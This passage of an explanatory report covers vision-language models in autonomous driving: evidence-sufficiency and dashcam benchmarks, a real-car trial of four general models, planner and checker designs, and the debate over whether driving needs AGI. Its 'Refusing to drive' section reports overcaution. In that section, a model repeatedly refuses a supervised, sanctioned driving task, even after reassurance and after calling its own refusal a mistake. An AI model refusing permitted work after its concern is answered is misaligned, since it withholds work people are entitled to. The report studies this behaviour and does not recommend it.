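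None of the six is a frontier model, and GPT-4o, the strongest model in the tests by Xie and colleagues, dates from 2024. The results show that a model can get a respectable score on driving questions by using language priors, but they don't show how often today's largest models rely on them.

### Answering when the evidence is missing

A black image is an artificial test, since a working camera nearly always shows something. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) removes only the evidence that a particular question requires. For instance, a model may need images from several moments to tell whether a car is moving. One version of the question includes these images. The other leaves out the earlier ones, so the model should abstain even if the car is still visible.

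Five open models still answered between 30% and 71% of the questions after the researchers removed the necessary evidence. The best of them, Gemma-4-12B, gave the right answer with the evidence and abstained without it for only 44% of the questions. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of the motion questions correctly with the evidence, but did both for only about 1% of them. For about half of the motion questions, it could mark everything it needed to look at in the images, but it didn't recognise that one moment was too little to judge a car's motion.

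A driver who can't tell whether a car is moving still has to act as if it might be, perhaps by slowing down. A guess is useful for this as long as the rest of the system treats it as a guess. The models in this test gave their guesses as ordinary answers, so a planner that received one could not distinguish it from an answer the model had grounds for, and would have no basis for extra caution.

### Hazards that are not there

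When Gangisetty and colleagues asked models to explain their answers briefly, some gave wrong answers and cited wet roads or blocked views that the images didn't show. Either condition would normally justify caution. If such an answer controlled the brakes, the car could stop for no reason with other vehicles behind it.

*Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in larger models. The study tested 25 models on 1,709 dashcam clips of collisions and other rare events, using 16 images from each clip. The models often missed the event, and they also described vehicles that did not exist or actions that nobody took. When asked what was unusual or dangerous in a clip, a model might invent a scenario instead of answering that it saw nothing of the kind.

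GPT-5 flagged something unusual or dangerous in 97.8% of the clips, but its explanation matched the real event in only 46.5%. In about half of the clips, it flagged something for a wrong or incomplete reason. An explanation had to identify the cause, the road users responsible and the timing, and describing a collision as a near miss also counted as a failure. Not all of the failed explanations were therefore inventions. Manalu and colleagues give examples of invented hazards but don't report how often they occur.

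The 97.8% is also weak evidence that GPT-5 can tell dangerous scenes from ordinary ones, because every clip contains a rare event and a program that always answered "yes" would score 100%. A test that included ordinary clips would show how often GPT-5 reports danger on a quiet street. That rate matters a great deal when nearly all driving is ordinary, as the earlier arithmetic on detectors showed.

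The wording of the question seems to cause part of the problem. "What is dangerous in this sequence of frames?" implies that something is dangerous. GPT-5 explained 36.9% of clips correctly when asked that question, 20.0% when asked what was unusual, and 31.2% when asked for a detailed description. Safety monitoring requires asking about danger repeatedly, mostly in scenes where there is none, so it relies on the kind of question that invites a made-up answer.

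Giving the models a better view of the event helped only a little. In clips where the event was brief, Manalu and colleagues took all 16 images from the event itself, and GPT-5's average accuracy over all questions rose from 34.4% to 38.2%. A shortage of relevant images therefore explains little of its failure.

### Conventions from elsewhere

Much of what people know about roads is true only in some places. In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) collected 500 road scenes from Bangladesh, with rickshaws, roadside markets and people crossing wherever they can. The researchers judged that in 285 of these scenes, a model might wrongly assume Western features such as zebra crossings or marked lanes. Three open models almost never flagged this risk.

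That is weak evidence that the models made the mistake. Their instructions warned them not to invent such features, so a model that followed them could reasonably report no problem. The study also didn't count how often the models invented a crossing. The models did badly at other tasks, such as distinguishing hazards that needed an immediate response from ones that might develop later. But the study had no matching set of Western scenes, so it can't show whether unfamiliar customs were the reason.

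In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four general-purpose models drive a real 2022 Toyota Corolla around a course marked with cones in an empty car park. The models had probably received little or no training in driving. They could request images from the front cameras, set the steering and speed for 5 to 60 seconds, or stop the car. An add-on computer carried out the commands, and the car went no faster than about 8 mph. A safety driver sat at the wheel with a foot over the brake.

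The course was 127 metres long, with one left turn, two right turns and a finish zone marked by blue cones. While a model worked out its next command, the car kept following the current one until it ran out. Each model had up to three attempts in a single conversation, and after each failure it had to write down what had gone wrong. The table shows how far each attempt got.

| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Median delay before a driving command |
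|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49% | 100% | – | 4.9 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 seconds |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 seconds |

Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first turn, where the models misjudged which side of a diagonal line of cones the lane was on. Sol tried to stay between green cones on the left and red ones on the right, but the colours had no meaning on this course. After its second attempt, it wrote that its decisive error was assuming that colour marked the side of the lane.

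Sol may have picked up the idea from shipping. In American harbours, a ship coming in from the sea keeps green buoys on its left and red ones on its right. Nothing in the trial confirms this, but if so, Sol applied a real convention in the wrong place. Fable misread the same line of cones without mentioning colour, so the assumption about colour was not the only way to misread them.

Recognising the mistake didn't help Sol. Before its third attempt, it wrote that it would ignore the colours and keep the line of cones on its left, but it then sent two commands to drive straight ahead and left the course at the same place. This was partly due to the car, which reached 2.8 metres per second when Sol had commanded 1. Grok also failed to fix a problem it had identified. After its second attempt, it correctly concluded that it should send each new command before the previous one ran out, but in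 its third attempt every new command came after the car had already stopped.

The other two models did use their conclusions to drive better. Fable identified the diagonal line as the left edge of the lane, kept it on the correct side and got almost halfway. Astra had sped up too early on its first attempt. On its second, it drove more slowly, looked at the road 33 times instead of 13 and finished the course.

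Astra took 4 minutes and 44 seconds to reach the finish zone, at an average speed of about 1 mph. A person would need well under a minute. Astra's commands were also based on old images, because the car typically moved about 4 metres between when the camera took an image and when the next command took effect. At 45 mph, a car would travel about 100 metres during Astra's typical delay and 450 metres during Fable's.

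The ranking is uncertain because each model had only one trial, and its attempts were not independent. The scoring counted progress only while the car was within 4 metres of the centre of the course. With a 3-metre limit, Astra's first attempt would have scored 17% instead of 49%. The instructions also gave all the models a misleading example, in which a right-angle turn took more than twice as long as it did in the trials. In late September 2026, Ramabadran and colleagues' online leaderboard showed only the same four trials.

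It is still remarkable that a general-purpose model completed the course. The trial gives only one example of a model applying a convention where it does not fit, but the example is unusually well documented because each model had to output a reason for every command.

### Refusing to drive

While Ramabadran and colleagues were developing the test, Astra often refused to drive. It replied that it could not issue commands to a physical car, even though this one was in an empty car park with a human driver supervising. Sol drove consistently with the same instructions and controls.

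The researchers tried to reassure Astra by explaining that the driver had a licence and kept a foot over the brake, and that the car had already completed more than ten supervised runs. Astra then refused even earlier, before requesting any information from the car. In some conversations it reported that it was ready, then refused when the operator gave the signal to start. In another, it described an earlier refusal as a mistake and then refused again.

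A general rule against taking control of a real vehicle is sensible for a model that needs five seconds to react. The safety driver ended all ten failed attempts in the final trials by braking. But the models' refusals to drive did not reflect how well they could drive. Astra refused most often and later drove best, while Sol was willing from the start and never got past the first turn.

The refusals did not reflect the danger either. Astra's behaviour varied with how the researchers presented the task, while the danger stayed much the same. Ramabadran and colleagues also cite a test with a robot arm in which Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions. Its caution seems to have depended on how closely a situation resembled something it had learned to avoid, and a supervised test was a closer match than some harmful instructions were.

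Models show milder forms of misplaced caution in tests with recorded scenes. The models that Nguyen and colleagues tested declined to answer 7% to 17% of the questions for which they had all the evidence they needed.

A model's refusal to steer does little harm when the car is parked. At 45 mph, the car keeps moving after a refusal, so another part of the system has to be ready to take over at once.

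### Is breadth the cause, or weak grounding?

The dashcam test suggests that broad knowledge did not cause these errors, because models with a narrower focus did worse. Seven models with extra training on driving data each got at most 10.0% of the events right on average, compared with 34.8% for GPT-5 and 18.5% for a general-purpose Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion parameters. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the specialists were all small and some started from older models. The best specialist beat a related general-purpose model of about the same size, which scored 4.4%, but the specialist had trained on material from one of the two collections that supplied the clips.

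Narrow systems over-generalise too, as Waymo's cars did with stopped school buses and PlanT 2.0 did with a mailbox.

A training experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is better evidence that broad knowledge does not cause unsupported answers. They gave two of their models extra training on pairs of questions with and without the necessary evidence. Gemma's rate of answering without enough evidence then fell from 30% to 0.4%, and Qwen3-VL's fell from 51% to 1.7%. Both also became more accurate when they had the evidence. The training adjusted only a small part of each network, so the models presumably kept most of their general knowledge. The test questions came from new scenes, but the researchers built them in the same way as the training questions, so the models may partly have learned how this benchmark removes evidence.

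Weak grounding can have two causes. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) points out that when a planner hardly reacts to damaged images, one can't tell whether its network failed to register the visual evidence or registered it without using it to plan the path. Better cameras would not fix the second problem, which LLaVA-1.5 showed in question answering when it could name the damage to an image but still answered "going ahead".

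Poor grounding explains the invented wet roads but not Astra's refusals. Astra refused because it correctly recognised that the car was real. It applied a general rule to a situation it had identified correctly, much as Waymo's cars did with the school buses. Breadth of knowledge matters here, because a narrow planner that has learned nothing about harbour buoys or the dangers of AI-controlled machines can't misapply that knowledge. A model that can read may also mistake text in a scene for an instruction.

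Sol's mistake with the cones is partly of each kind. The green and red cones were real, and Sol could not tell from the colours alone whether they meant anything. But the cones along the left edge were of several colours, as Sol noted before its third attempt, which ruled out the idea that colour marked the side of the lane.

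## How can engineers limit what general knowledge does to the driving?

Engineers can limit the harm from a vision-language model's mistakes by restricting what the model may do in the car, or by training it differently. Each approach has drawbacks. If the model is used only to train the driving system, it can't help with a scene that the training left out. If other software checks the model's planned path, that software usually has less information about the scene than the model does.

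The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes language that developers use in training, language that a car uses for planning, and language that explains a decision afterwards. The last kind can't affect where the car goes. The table compares five ways of controlling the other two.

| Design | What the broad model can influence | How fast it must answer | What happens when it is wrong |
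|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | The training of a smaller model | No limit | The smaller model learns the error unless someone finds it |
| Slow adviser | The priorities of a faster planner | Before the scene changes | The planner may follow bad advice |
| Proposer with a checker | The path | Several times a second | The checker stops only paths that break its rules |
| Training to use the image and abstain | Depends on its role | Depends on its role | Fewer unsupported answers, but something else must drive when it abstains |
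| Further training on driving | Depends on its role | Depends on its role | Fewer irrelevant habits, but perhaps less useful knowledge too |

One scene shows how the first three differ. A car is following a flatbed truck at 45 mph. The truck is carrying a stop sign to some roadworks, and the sign is upright and facing the car. The car should keep following at a safe distance, but a system that obeys every stop sign it detects would stop in moving traffic.

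### The model as a teacher

A smaller driving model can learn from recordings that a broad model has labelled, or it can learn to imitate the broad model's output, which engineers call distillation. Waymo trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run in a car, and smaller "student" models that learn to reproduce what they do. In *DSDrive* (2025), a large vision-language model analyses driving scenes step by step, and a compact language model learns from its answers. *VERDI* (2025) uses a vision-language model only during training, to align the driving network's internal features with those of the vision-language model's written reasoning. It reports that leaving the vision-language model out of the car makes the car's model more than ten times faster.

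The teacher can spend minutes analyzing the truck, and people can check its answer before any car learns from it. If the answer is that the sign is cargo, the student learns to drive on in that recording. It might correctly learn that a sign moving with a truck doesn't apply to traffic. But it might also learn to ignore any stop sign near a truck, which would be dangerous where a truck has parked beside a real one. To learn the difference, the student needs examples of trucks carrying signs and of trucks parked beside real ones.

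A teacher model's scattered errors matter less than its consistent ones. If 1% of the 3.7 million explanations used to train Alpamayo 2 Super were wrong, it would have trained on 37,000 wrong explanations. Scattered errors would partly cancel out, but if the teacher always misjudged the same kind of scene, the student would reliably learn to misjudge it too.

The gains from reasoning labels in the *nuReasoning* experiment suggest that teaching can work well, but the training clips resembled the test clips. A teacher can't help with a scene the car meets for the first time on the road.

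### The model as a slow adviser

A model with broad general knowledge can help a car handle new scenes, but it may be too slow to control the car. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov gave Understanding AI the example of something appearing from behind a parked car, when "milliseconds really matter". Waymo also considers vision-language models too weak at judging space to drive on their own. Its vision-language model therefore sends hints to a network that also receives data from the faster sensor software.

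Tian, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *DriveVLM*, tested a similar system in a Li Auto car with two processors. One processor ran a fast end-to-end driving system. The other ran a vision-language model that took 410 milliseconds per answer on average, during which a car at 45 mph travels about 8 metres. The model described the scene, picked out the objects that mattered and suggested a rough path. The fast system could refine this path or drive without it.

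In an open-loop test on nuScenes, the advice improved the planning:

| System | Average path error (m) | Collision rate of planned paths |
|---|---|---|
| Fast planner alone (VAD) | 0.37 | 0.14% |
| Vision-language model | 0.40 | 0.27% |
| Both together | 0.31 | 0.10% |

The vision-language model improved the planner, even though the planner already performed better than the model did on its own. But the nuScenes dataset contains mostly everyday driving, so the result is little evidence of how the combination would handle a truck carrying stop signs.

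Mobileye's adviser has less influence on the path. According to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), the adviser gives the planner guidance about what a scene means, but never a path. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, lists possible effects such as driving more conservatively, not overtaking or preferring to give way.

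These examples all make the car more cautious, which doesn't help with the truck. Suppose the fast system detects the stop sign and starts to brake. The adviser recognises the sign as cargo but can't cancel the stop if it can only add caution. If engineers let it cancel stops, it could also cancel a necessary one, for instance by misclassifying a real temporary sign on a roadworks trailer as cargo.

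An adviser that can only make the car more cautious is the safer choice, although needless braking also has risks. It could help a car that is about to drive over a fire hose or past a burning vehicle, but not one that brakes needlessly for a billboard.

A car can also fail to consult its language model when it needs to. *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (2026) describes a system that drives without a language model and consults one only when its own path scores too low. *VLMPlanner* (2025) varies how often it consults the language model depending on how complex the scene is. Both methods save time, but a single truck on an open road is a simple scene, and the fast planner may give its path a high score because it has detected the stop sign with high confidence.

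A planner can also use advice badly. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model list facts about each scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. They trained a network to use these facts when choosing among 32 paths from an existing planner. Removing the facts changed the network's choice in more than a third of the frames, so it was using them. But it scored 35.5 points with the facts and 36.7 without, a difference within the margin of error. Only about half of its chosen paths were consistent with the facts. The network also did worse than the original planner on its own, so a better network might benefit from the advice.

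Mobileye assigns decisions that "don't affect safety" to its slow system, which is hard to reconcile with its own example of a police officer blocking a lane. Schwiger explains that the safety system will avoid hitting the officer, but the slow system has to recognise the officer's signal as an order. If the car disobeys the order, it could drive into the path of other traffic. One of Waymo's recalls involved a collision after a car stopped obeying an officer it could no longer see.

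Li Auto has moved away from this division of work. It had expected the fast system to handle 95% of everyday driving and the slow system the other 5%, according to KrASIA's *Li Auto advances in self-driving tech*. It released the combination in October 2024 but had committed to a single vision-language-action model by May 2025. According to KrASIA's *Li Auto’s E2E architect departs as company shifts focus to VLA*, its managers had concluded that adding a vision-language model couldn't close the gap in higher-order decision-making, though some experts considered the single-model approach largely untested in real conditions. Li Auto presented a successor, MindVLA-o1, in March 2026 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). Using a single model avoids the problem of the fast system ignoring the slow system's advice, but it also removes the separate fast system that could have limited the effect of bad advice.

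### A path that a checker can reject

If the broad model plans the path itself, simpler software can check the path before the car follows it. The best-known rules for such a checker are Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. No car can guarantee that others won't hit it, so the goal is a car that never causes an accident.

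The five rules cover safe distance, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding crashes, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*. Each rule combines a condition with a response, usually a way of coming to a stop. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the car will not collide if it starts the response while the condition still holds. This guarantee depends on assumptions about how other road users behave.

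The safe distance behind another car follows from a worst case. The front car, travelling at speed $v_f$, brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$. The rear car, travelling at $v_r$, accelerates at $a$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$. The rear car needs a gap at least as large as the difference between the two stopping distances:

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}.$$

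If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), the response time is half a second, and $a$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 40 metres. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an arrangement in which a simple controller takes over when the car violates the condition and hands back control once there is a comfortable margin.

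Mobileye uses one system to propose a path, a second to judge it and a third to supply an alternative. NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a conventional safety system in parallel with an end-to-end one, and a human driver must also supervise. NVIDIA says Alpamayo runs on the end-to-end side. This is presumably a smaller version, since the company describes the large Alpamayo models as teachers that are not meant to run in cars.

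Waymo's checker tests each path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale on which it operates.

A broad model that proposes the car's path must also respond much faster than one that only advises. *FlashDriveVLA* reduced the response time of the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1 from 769 to 158 milliseconds. At 45 mph, a car would travel about 3 metres before the model responds, instead of about 15.

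A collision checker would not catch the mistake if the broad model took the sign on the truck's load for a real one and proposed to stop. The safe-distance rule already allows for any car braking as hard as it can, and the car behind is responsible for leaving enough room. Stopping and driving on at a safe distance both comply with the rule, so the checker would accept either path.

A closed road shows the same weakness more clearly. A path through an empty closed lane passes every collision test until a worker or a machine comes into view. A path through the clear lanes beside a burning vehicle also passes. Engineers can add a rule against entering closed lanes, but it works only if some part of the system recognises the closure. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes even though their checker covers traffic laws.

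### Can the broad model inform the checker?

A vision-language model could supply a checker with some of the facts it lacks. Jain and colleagues tried this with the same lists of facts, using a rule-based program to reject any path that violated one of five conditions, for example by entering an oncoming lane or crossing the stop line at a red light. This raised the planner's score on a difficult open benchmark from 41.2 to 43.6.

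It is unclear whether the facts caused the improvement. As a control, Jain and colleagues changed the path in the same frames without consulting any facts. The fact-based program scored 2.0 points higher than this control, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 4.2. With exact facts from maps and the data set's annotations, its advantage over a matching control was 3.6 points, and the interval excluded zero. Correct facts therefore seem useful, but the vision-language model made too many mistakes. It missed about a third of red lights in real images. When the program changed a path, the simulator confirmed the supposed violation only 40% of the time.

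Another version used only the stated free distance to limit how far the car could go. It gained 3.7 points in ordinary-benchmark scenes where the original planner failed, but lost 2.1 points in the others. At these rates, the planner would have to fail in about 36% of scenes for the gains to offset the losses, and it failed in only 3%. Even in the difficult scenes, facts from unrelated scenes worked about as well as facts from the correct scene, so the benefit may have come simply from stopping earlier.

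The facts were also least reliable in unfamiliar situations. The stated free distance was within 2 metres of the true distance in about nine out of ten groups of common scenes, but in only half of the groups of rare scenes. Because the list had no entry for road closures, the program could not have kept the car out of a closed lane.

One clear advantage of the method is that every change to a path comes with a stated reason, so an investigator can check whether the reason was true. This is harder with a network that mixes the model's output with everything else the network has learned.

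### Training a model to look and to abstain

Engineers can try to make a model depend more on the image, whatever its role. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues described earlier, extra training reduced one model's rate of answering without enough evidence from 30% to 0.4%. But a car moving at 45 mph still needs a path when its model doesn't answer, so this training doesn't replace a fast driver or a cautious default.

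Confidence is a poor guide to when a model should abstain. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on clean and damaged images. When they added glare to nuScenes images, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 42.1% to 29.5%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence stayed above 90% and rose slightly, so a confidence threshold would hardly have made it abstain more often.

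Mammen and colleagues also tested a method that needs no further training. It uses the model's attention, a measure of which parts of the image influence its answer, to strengthen the relevant evidence. The table shows accuracy on clean images and the change in percentage points with this method, for questions from French driving theory tests and questions about objects in nuScenes scenes.

| Model | Theory test | Change | nuScenes questions | Change |
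|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% | +3.2 | 42.1% | −0.2 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 55.2% | +0.8 | 38.0% | −0.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8% | +0.5 | 44.5% | −4.0 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B (trained for driving) | 50.4% | +1.3 | 35.3% | +1.3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (trained for driving) | 45.5% | +7.4 | 50.0% | +8.0 |

Alpamayo 1.5 gained a lot on both sets but lost 4.1 points on a third, about distances and directions. Mammen and colleagues point out that strengthening parts of an image adds no information about motion. Since the method can make a model worse, developers would have to test it for each model and task.

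Another method compares several descriptions of the same scene. Long, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, had three small models write ten descriptions each and converted every description into a row of numbers. They then split the resulting table $M$ into two parts:

$$M = R + E.$$

$R$ contains the main patterns that the descriptions share, and $E$ contains the remainder. The method selects the description with the smallest remainder. It was 87% accurate at finding descriptions without invented details, and took 51% to 67% less time than having the models debate one another.

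The method works when each model produces a different false detail, but models that share a language prior may all produce the same one. It could also discard a correct description of an unusual scene. If 29 descriptions mention a stop sign ahead and one mentions that the sign is lying on a truck, the correct one probably has the largest remainder.

### Further training and forgetting

Developers can also train a broad model on driving until it loses habits learned from other data. *Less is More* (2025) trains a vision-language model solely on driving behaviour so that it can "focus on" the task. Such training may well remove the boating rule that green and red markers show the sides of a channel, but it could also remove knowledge the car will need.

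Training on driving changes the network's weights to reduce errors on driving recordings. If some knowledge almost never affects those errors, nothing in the training preserves it. Funeral processions and harbour buoys are both nearly absent from such recordings, so the training doesn't favour keeping knowledge of funeral processions, which a car might need, over knowledge of buoys.

In the *DriveWAM* experiment, the video model lost the whole benefit of its pretraining unless it kept training on video prediction while learning to drive. Predicting video may itself be useful training for driving, so leaving it out could explain some of that loss.

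The theory test results are consistent with forgetting too. The two models trained for driving scored lowest, even though the questions were about driving. DriveFusionQA did worse than a general-purpose Gemma model of similar size. But these models started from different networks, so we can't tell from the comparison how much any of them forgot. Alpamayo's gain of 7.4 points from stronger image evidence also suggests that it still had some of the knowledge it needed and was using the image poorly.

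The usual remedy is to mix other material into the driving data. Tian and colleagues added samples from five other collections, each in equal proportion to their driving data. They report that this preserved the model's original abilities and left its driving scores almost unchanged. But four of the five collections were about traffic, so the mixture probably protected the model's knowledge of traffic more than its knowledge of the wider world.

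Developers can also leave the original network unchanged and train a small addition to it, as Jain and colleagues did. Their model produced a readable list of facts for only 7% of real scenes before this training and for all of them afterwards. Even with the original weights intact, the model's distance estimates remained much less reliable in rare scenes, where general knowledge was supposed to help most.

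## How much general intelligence does driving need?

Engineers who add a broad model to a car assume that driving sometimes takes general knowledge, but people have long disagreed about how much. Some argue that full self-driving needs *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Others think a specialised system is enough, either alone or with occasional human help. The record of robotaxis in selected cities best fits the view that a specialised system can work with occasional help. No car can yet drive everywhere, so nobody can test these views on one.

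### If anything can happen on a road

*Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* (kraemahz, 2022), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, asks whether only a machine with general intelligence could drive without supervision on any road. The argument is roughly that a car on unrestricted roads can meet anything that people do, and that to respond well it has to predict what they will do next, even when they mean it harm. Examples include people who box the car in, throw paint at its cameras or pose as road workers to steal its cargo. Predicting people can draw on anything one knows about them, and according to the argument, no specialised system knows that much.

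In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a related argument from edge cases, repeating an example he first gave in 2016. A driver who has hardly ever seen a parade can still reason that with so many people about, it is best to stop and wait. A self-driving car might fail to relate the crowd to what it has learned about individual pedestrians. Marcus concludes that cars need to reason, which is a weaker claim than saying they need every ability of a human mind.

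A commenter called quanticle replies to kraemahz that people don't handle ambushes well either. SAE International's definition of Level 5 supports this, because it covers only conditions that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage. Another commenter, ChristianKl, objects that a car only has to make the decisions people make in a few seconds, so it doesn't need most of what general intelligence is for.

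ChristianKl's objection is the better one, but it proves less than it seems to. A driver has only a few options, such as slowing down, waiting, going round or turning back, but choosing among them can still take broad knowledge. A jury likewise chooses between only two verdicts but may hear evidence about anything. ChristianKl gives an example from a woman who grew up in Karachi. When a motorcycle pulls up beside a car at a red light on a quiet road, drivers there start moving to avoid a mugging. Knowing when to make this simple move takes some knowledge of local crime.

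A specialised system can often manage without general intelligence because a cautious default, such as stopping, works in many situations. A car can stop for Marcus's parade without knowing what a parade is. The default fails when waiting does harm, as when stopped Waymo cars blocked fire crews during the San Francisco power cut. A third commenter, Viliam, suggests that criminals could also exploit it by blocking a road with cardboard figures to stop a self-driving car. How much general intelligence driving needs therefore depends on how often the default is wrong and how much damage it then does.

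### The case for a specialised driver

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is sceptical about self-driving cars, but in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019) he accepted that they don't need general human-level intelligence. Driving is a small part of what people can do, and engineers can narrow the task further by mapping the streets and choosing where the cars go. Waymo's crash record is the best evidence for this position. Its cars lack general intelligence but are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same kinds of street.

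This record refutes the claim that safe driving always needs AGI. It is weaker evidence that a specialised system is enough, because Waymo's system includes a vision-language model trained with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI, and gets help from remote staff. Waymo says the model helps, for example, when a police officer gives hand signals at the scene of a collision. Three months after publishing that example, Waymo recalled its cars over their response to officers directing traffic. General knowledge in the car was evidently not enough to prevent the fault, and Waymo hasn't published how much the model contributes to safety overall.

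Ed Olson of May Mobility told Tech Brew that a 16-year-old fresh from driver's education has a "superpower", the ability to reason through situations they have never seen. He expects that a car that understands how people behave will need much less data than one that memorises cases. But newly licensed teenagers crash more often per mile than experienced adults, despite having as much general intelligence, so safe driving also takes practice.

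### Can people supply the rest?

Koopman argues that the car needs general intelligence only occasionally and that a person can supply it. Unusual situations will never run out, and machine learning lacks the common sense that people have, so companies have people help the cars remotely. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* says that computers could handle about 98% of driving thirty years ago, but that it took until early 2026 for a car to complete even one cross-country drive. Koopman expects cars to need remote human help for the rest of this decade and probably the next. *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* adds that any useful robot will sometimes get stuck, so asking for help doesn't mean the technology has failed.

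The staffing figures from February give a rough idea of how much remote staff help. Waymo's cars drove about 340 miles for each hour that a remote worker was on duty. Assuming an average speed of 15 mph, a taxi driver would need almost 23 hours to cover that distance. Remote staff therefore supplied at most about 4% of the attention that drivers would have, and less if the staff were sometimes idle.

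Some of the human help has little to do with intelligence. Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) lists three groups of people who support Waymo's cars: agents who talk to passengers, staff who advise the cars, and gig workers who do tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Even a car with perfect judgement would need a person or a motor to close the door.

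After Cruise revealed how often its cars received remote help, Marcus drew a very different conclusion in *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, calling such driving semi-autonomous and saying it had nothing to do with AGI. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares Waymo's remote staff to air traffic controllers, because they provide context and the car decides how to use it. Marcus is right that assisted miles don't show what a car could do alone, but they do show that it can drive a long way with very little human judgement.

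The best objection to Koopman's position is that the person may be wrong, as his own examples show. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that asked a remote worker, on 12 January 2026, whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The worker's wrong answer led the car to pass the stopped bus illegally. Three human drivers also passed the bus. In San Francisco, a remote worker told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction and had a mishap with a crossing vehicle that had the right of way, but nobody was seriously injured.

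Neither question was hard to understand. The remote workers had general intelligence and still gave wrong answers, perhaps because they had a poor view or answered too quickly. Koopman suggests that a person may need 45 seconds or a minute to take over in a confusing scene.

### Driving as a yardstick for AGI

Brooks also argues that AGI can't arrive before machines can drive, because an AGI that can do everything people can would be able to drive. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, forecast that driverless cars would gradually join the traffic over the next 30 to 50 years. In 2019 Brooks concluded from this forecast that AGI was at least that far away.

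The logic is sound, but Urmson's forecast doesn't support the conclusion. He was predicting how long driverless cars would take to spread, which includes the time to build and sell them. A commenter pointed out that Urmson also expected small-scale services within five years. Brooks correctly replied that these would not be Level 5, but the time a technology takes to spread is still a poor estimate of the time it takes to invent. By the same logic, anyone with good reasons to expect AGI soon should also expect capable self-driving soon.

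Machines may also acquire abilities in a different order from people. GPT-6 Astra could work out how to drive around a car park, but it needed about five seconds per command. A model could become excellent at most mental work and still be too slow to drive in traffic. Whether it counted as AGI would depend on the definition, and we could infer little from Brooks's lower bound about when the rest of its abilities will arrive.

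Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on AI from 2017 to 2022, treats self-driving as a case study in reliability. He warned in a talk that self-driving was not a solved problem, and recalled riding in one of Google's cars in 2013 (Electrek, 2025). He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the ride was flawless and that he had thought the product was nearly ready. He described the years since as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% reliability takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. Tesla managed two or three nines in his five years there.

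If each added nine of reliability took the same amount of work, progress would be easier than Mobileye's calculation for rare situations implies. Under the heaviest-tailed distribution in that calculation, each tenfold cut in the share of unlearned situations would multiply the data needed by ten billion.

The number of nines also depends on what counts as a failure. Human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so 99.9996% of their miles are free of them, which is between five and six nines. Waymo's rate of 0.67 gives slightly more than six. Needing human help could also count as a failure. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, writes that robotaxis are believed to need help every few miles, although the companies don't publish the figure. By that measure, a car that needed help once every five miles would have less than one nine.

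Karpathy's lesson probably applies best to other tasks where mistakes are serious and hard to undo. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai made the same distinction to Axios, saying that a car can't "hit refresh" after an error. A person can often check an AI's written answer before using it, so an AI that writes answers may not need to be as reliable as one that drives.

### Which forecasts failed?

The industry's own forecasts have done badly. In 2017, Brooks collected 20 predictions by executives, and he has tracked them since. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. The sceptics have done better but have also made mistakes.

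| Forecast | Made by | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | Elon Musk, 2016 | Failed |
| A million Teslas that need no human attention will be on the road in 2020 | Elon Musk, 2019 | Failed |
| Tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within five years | Chris Urmson, 2019 | Failed |
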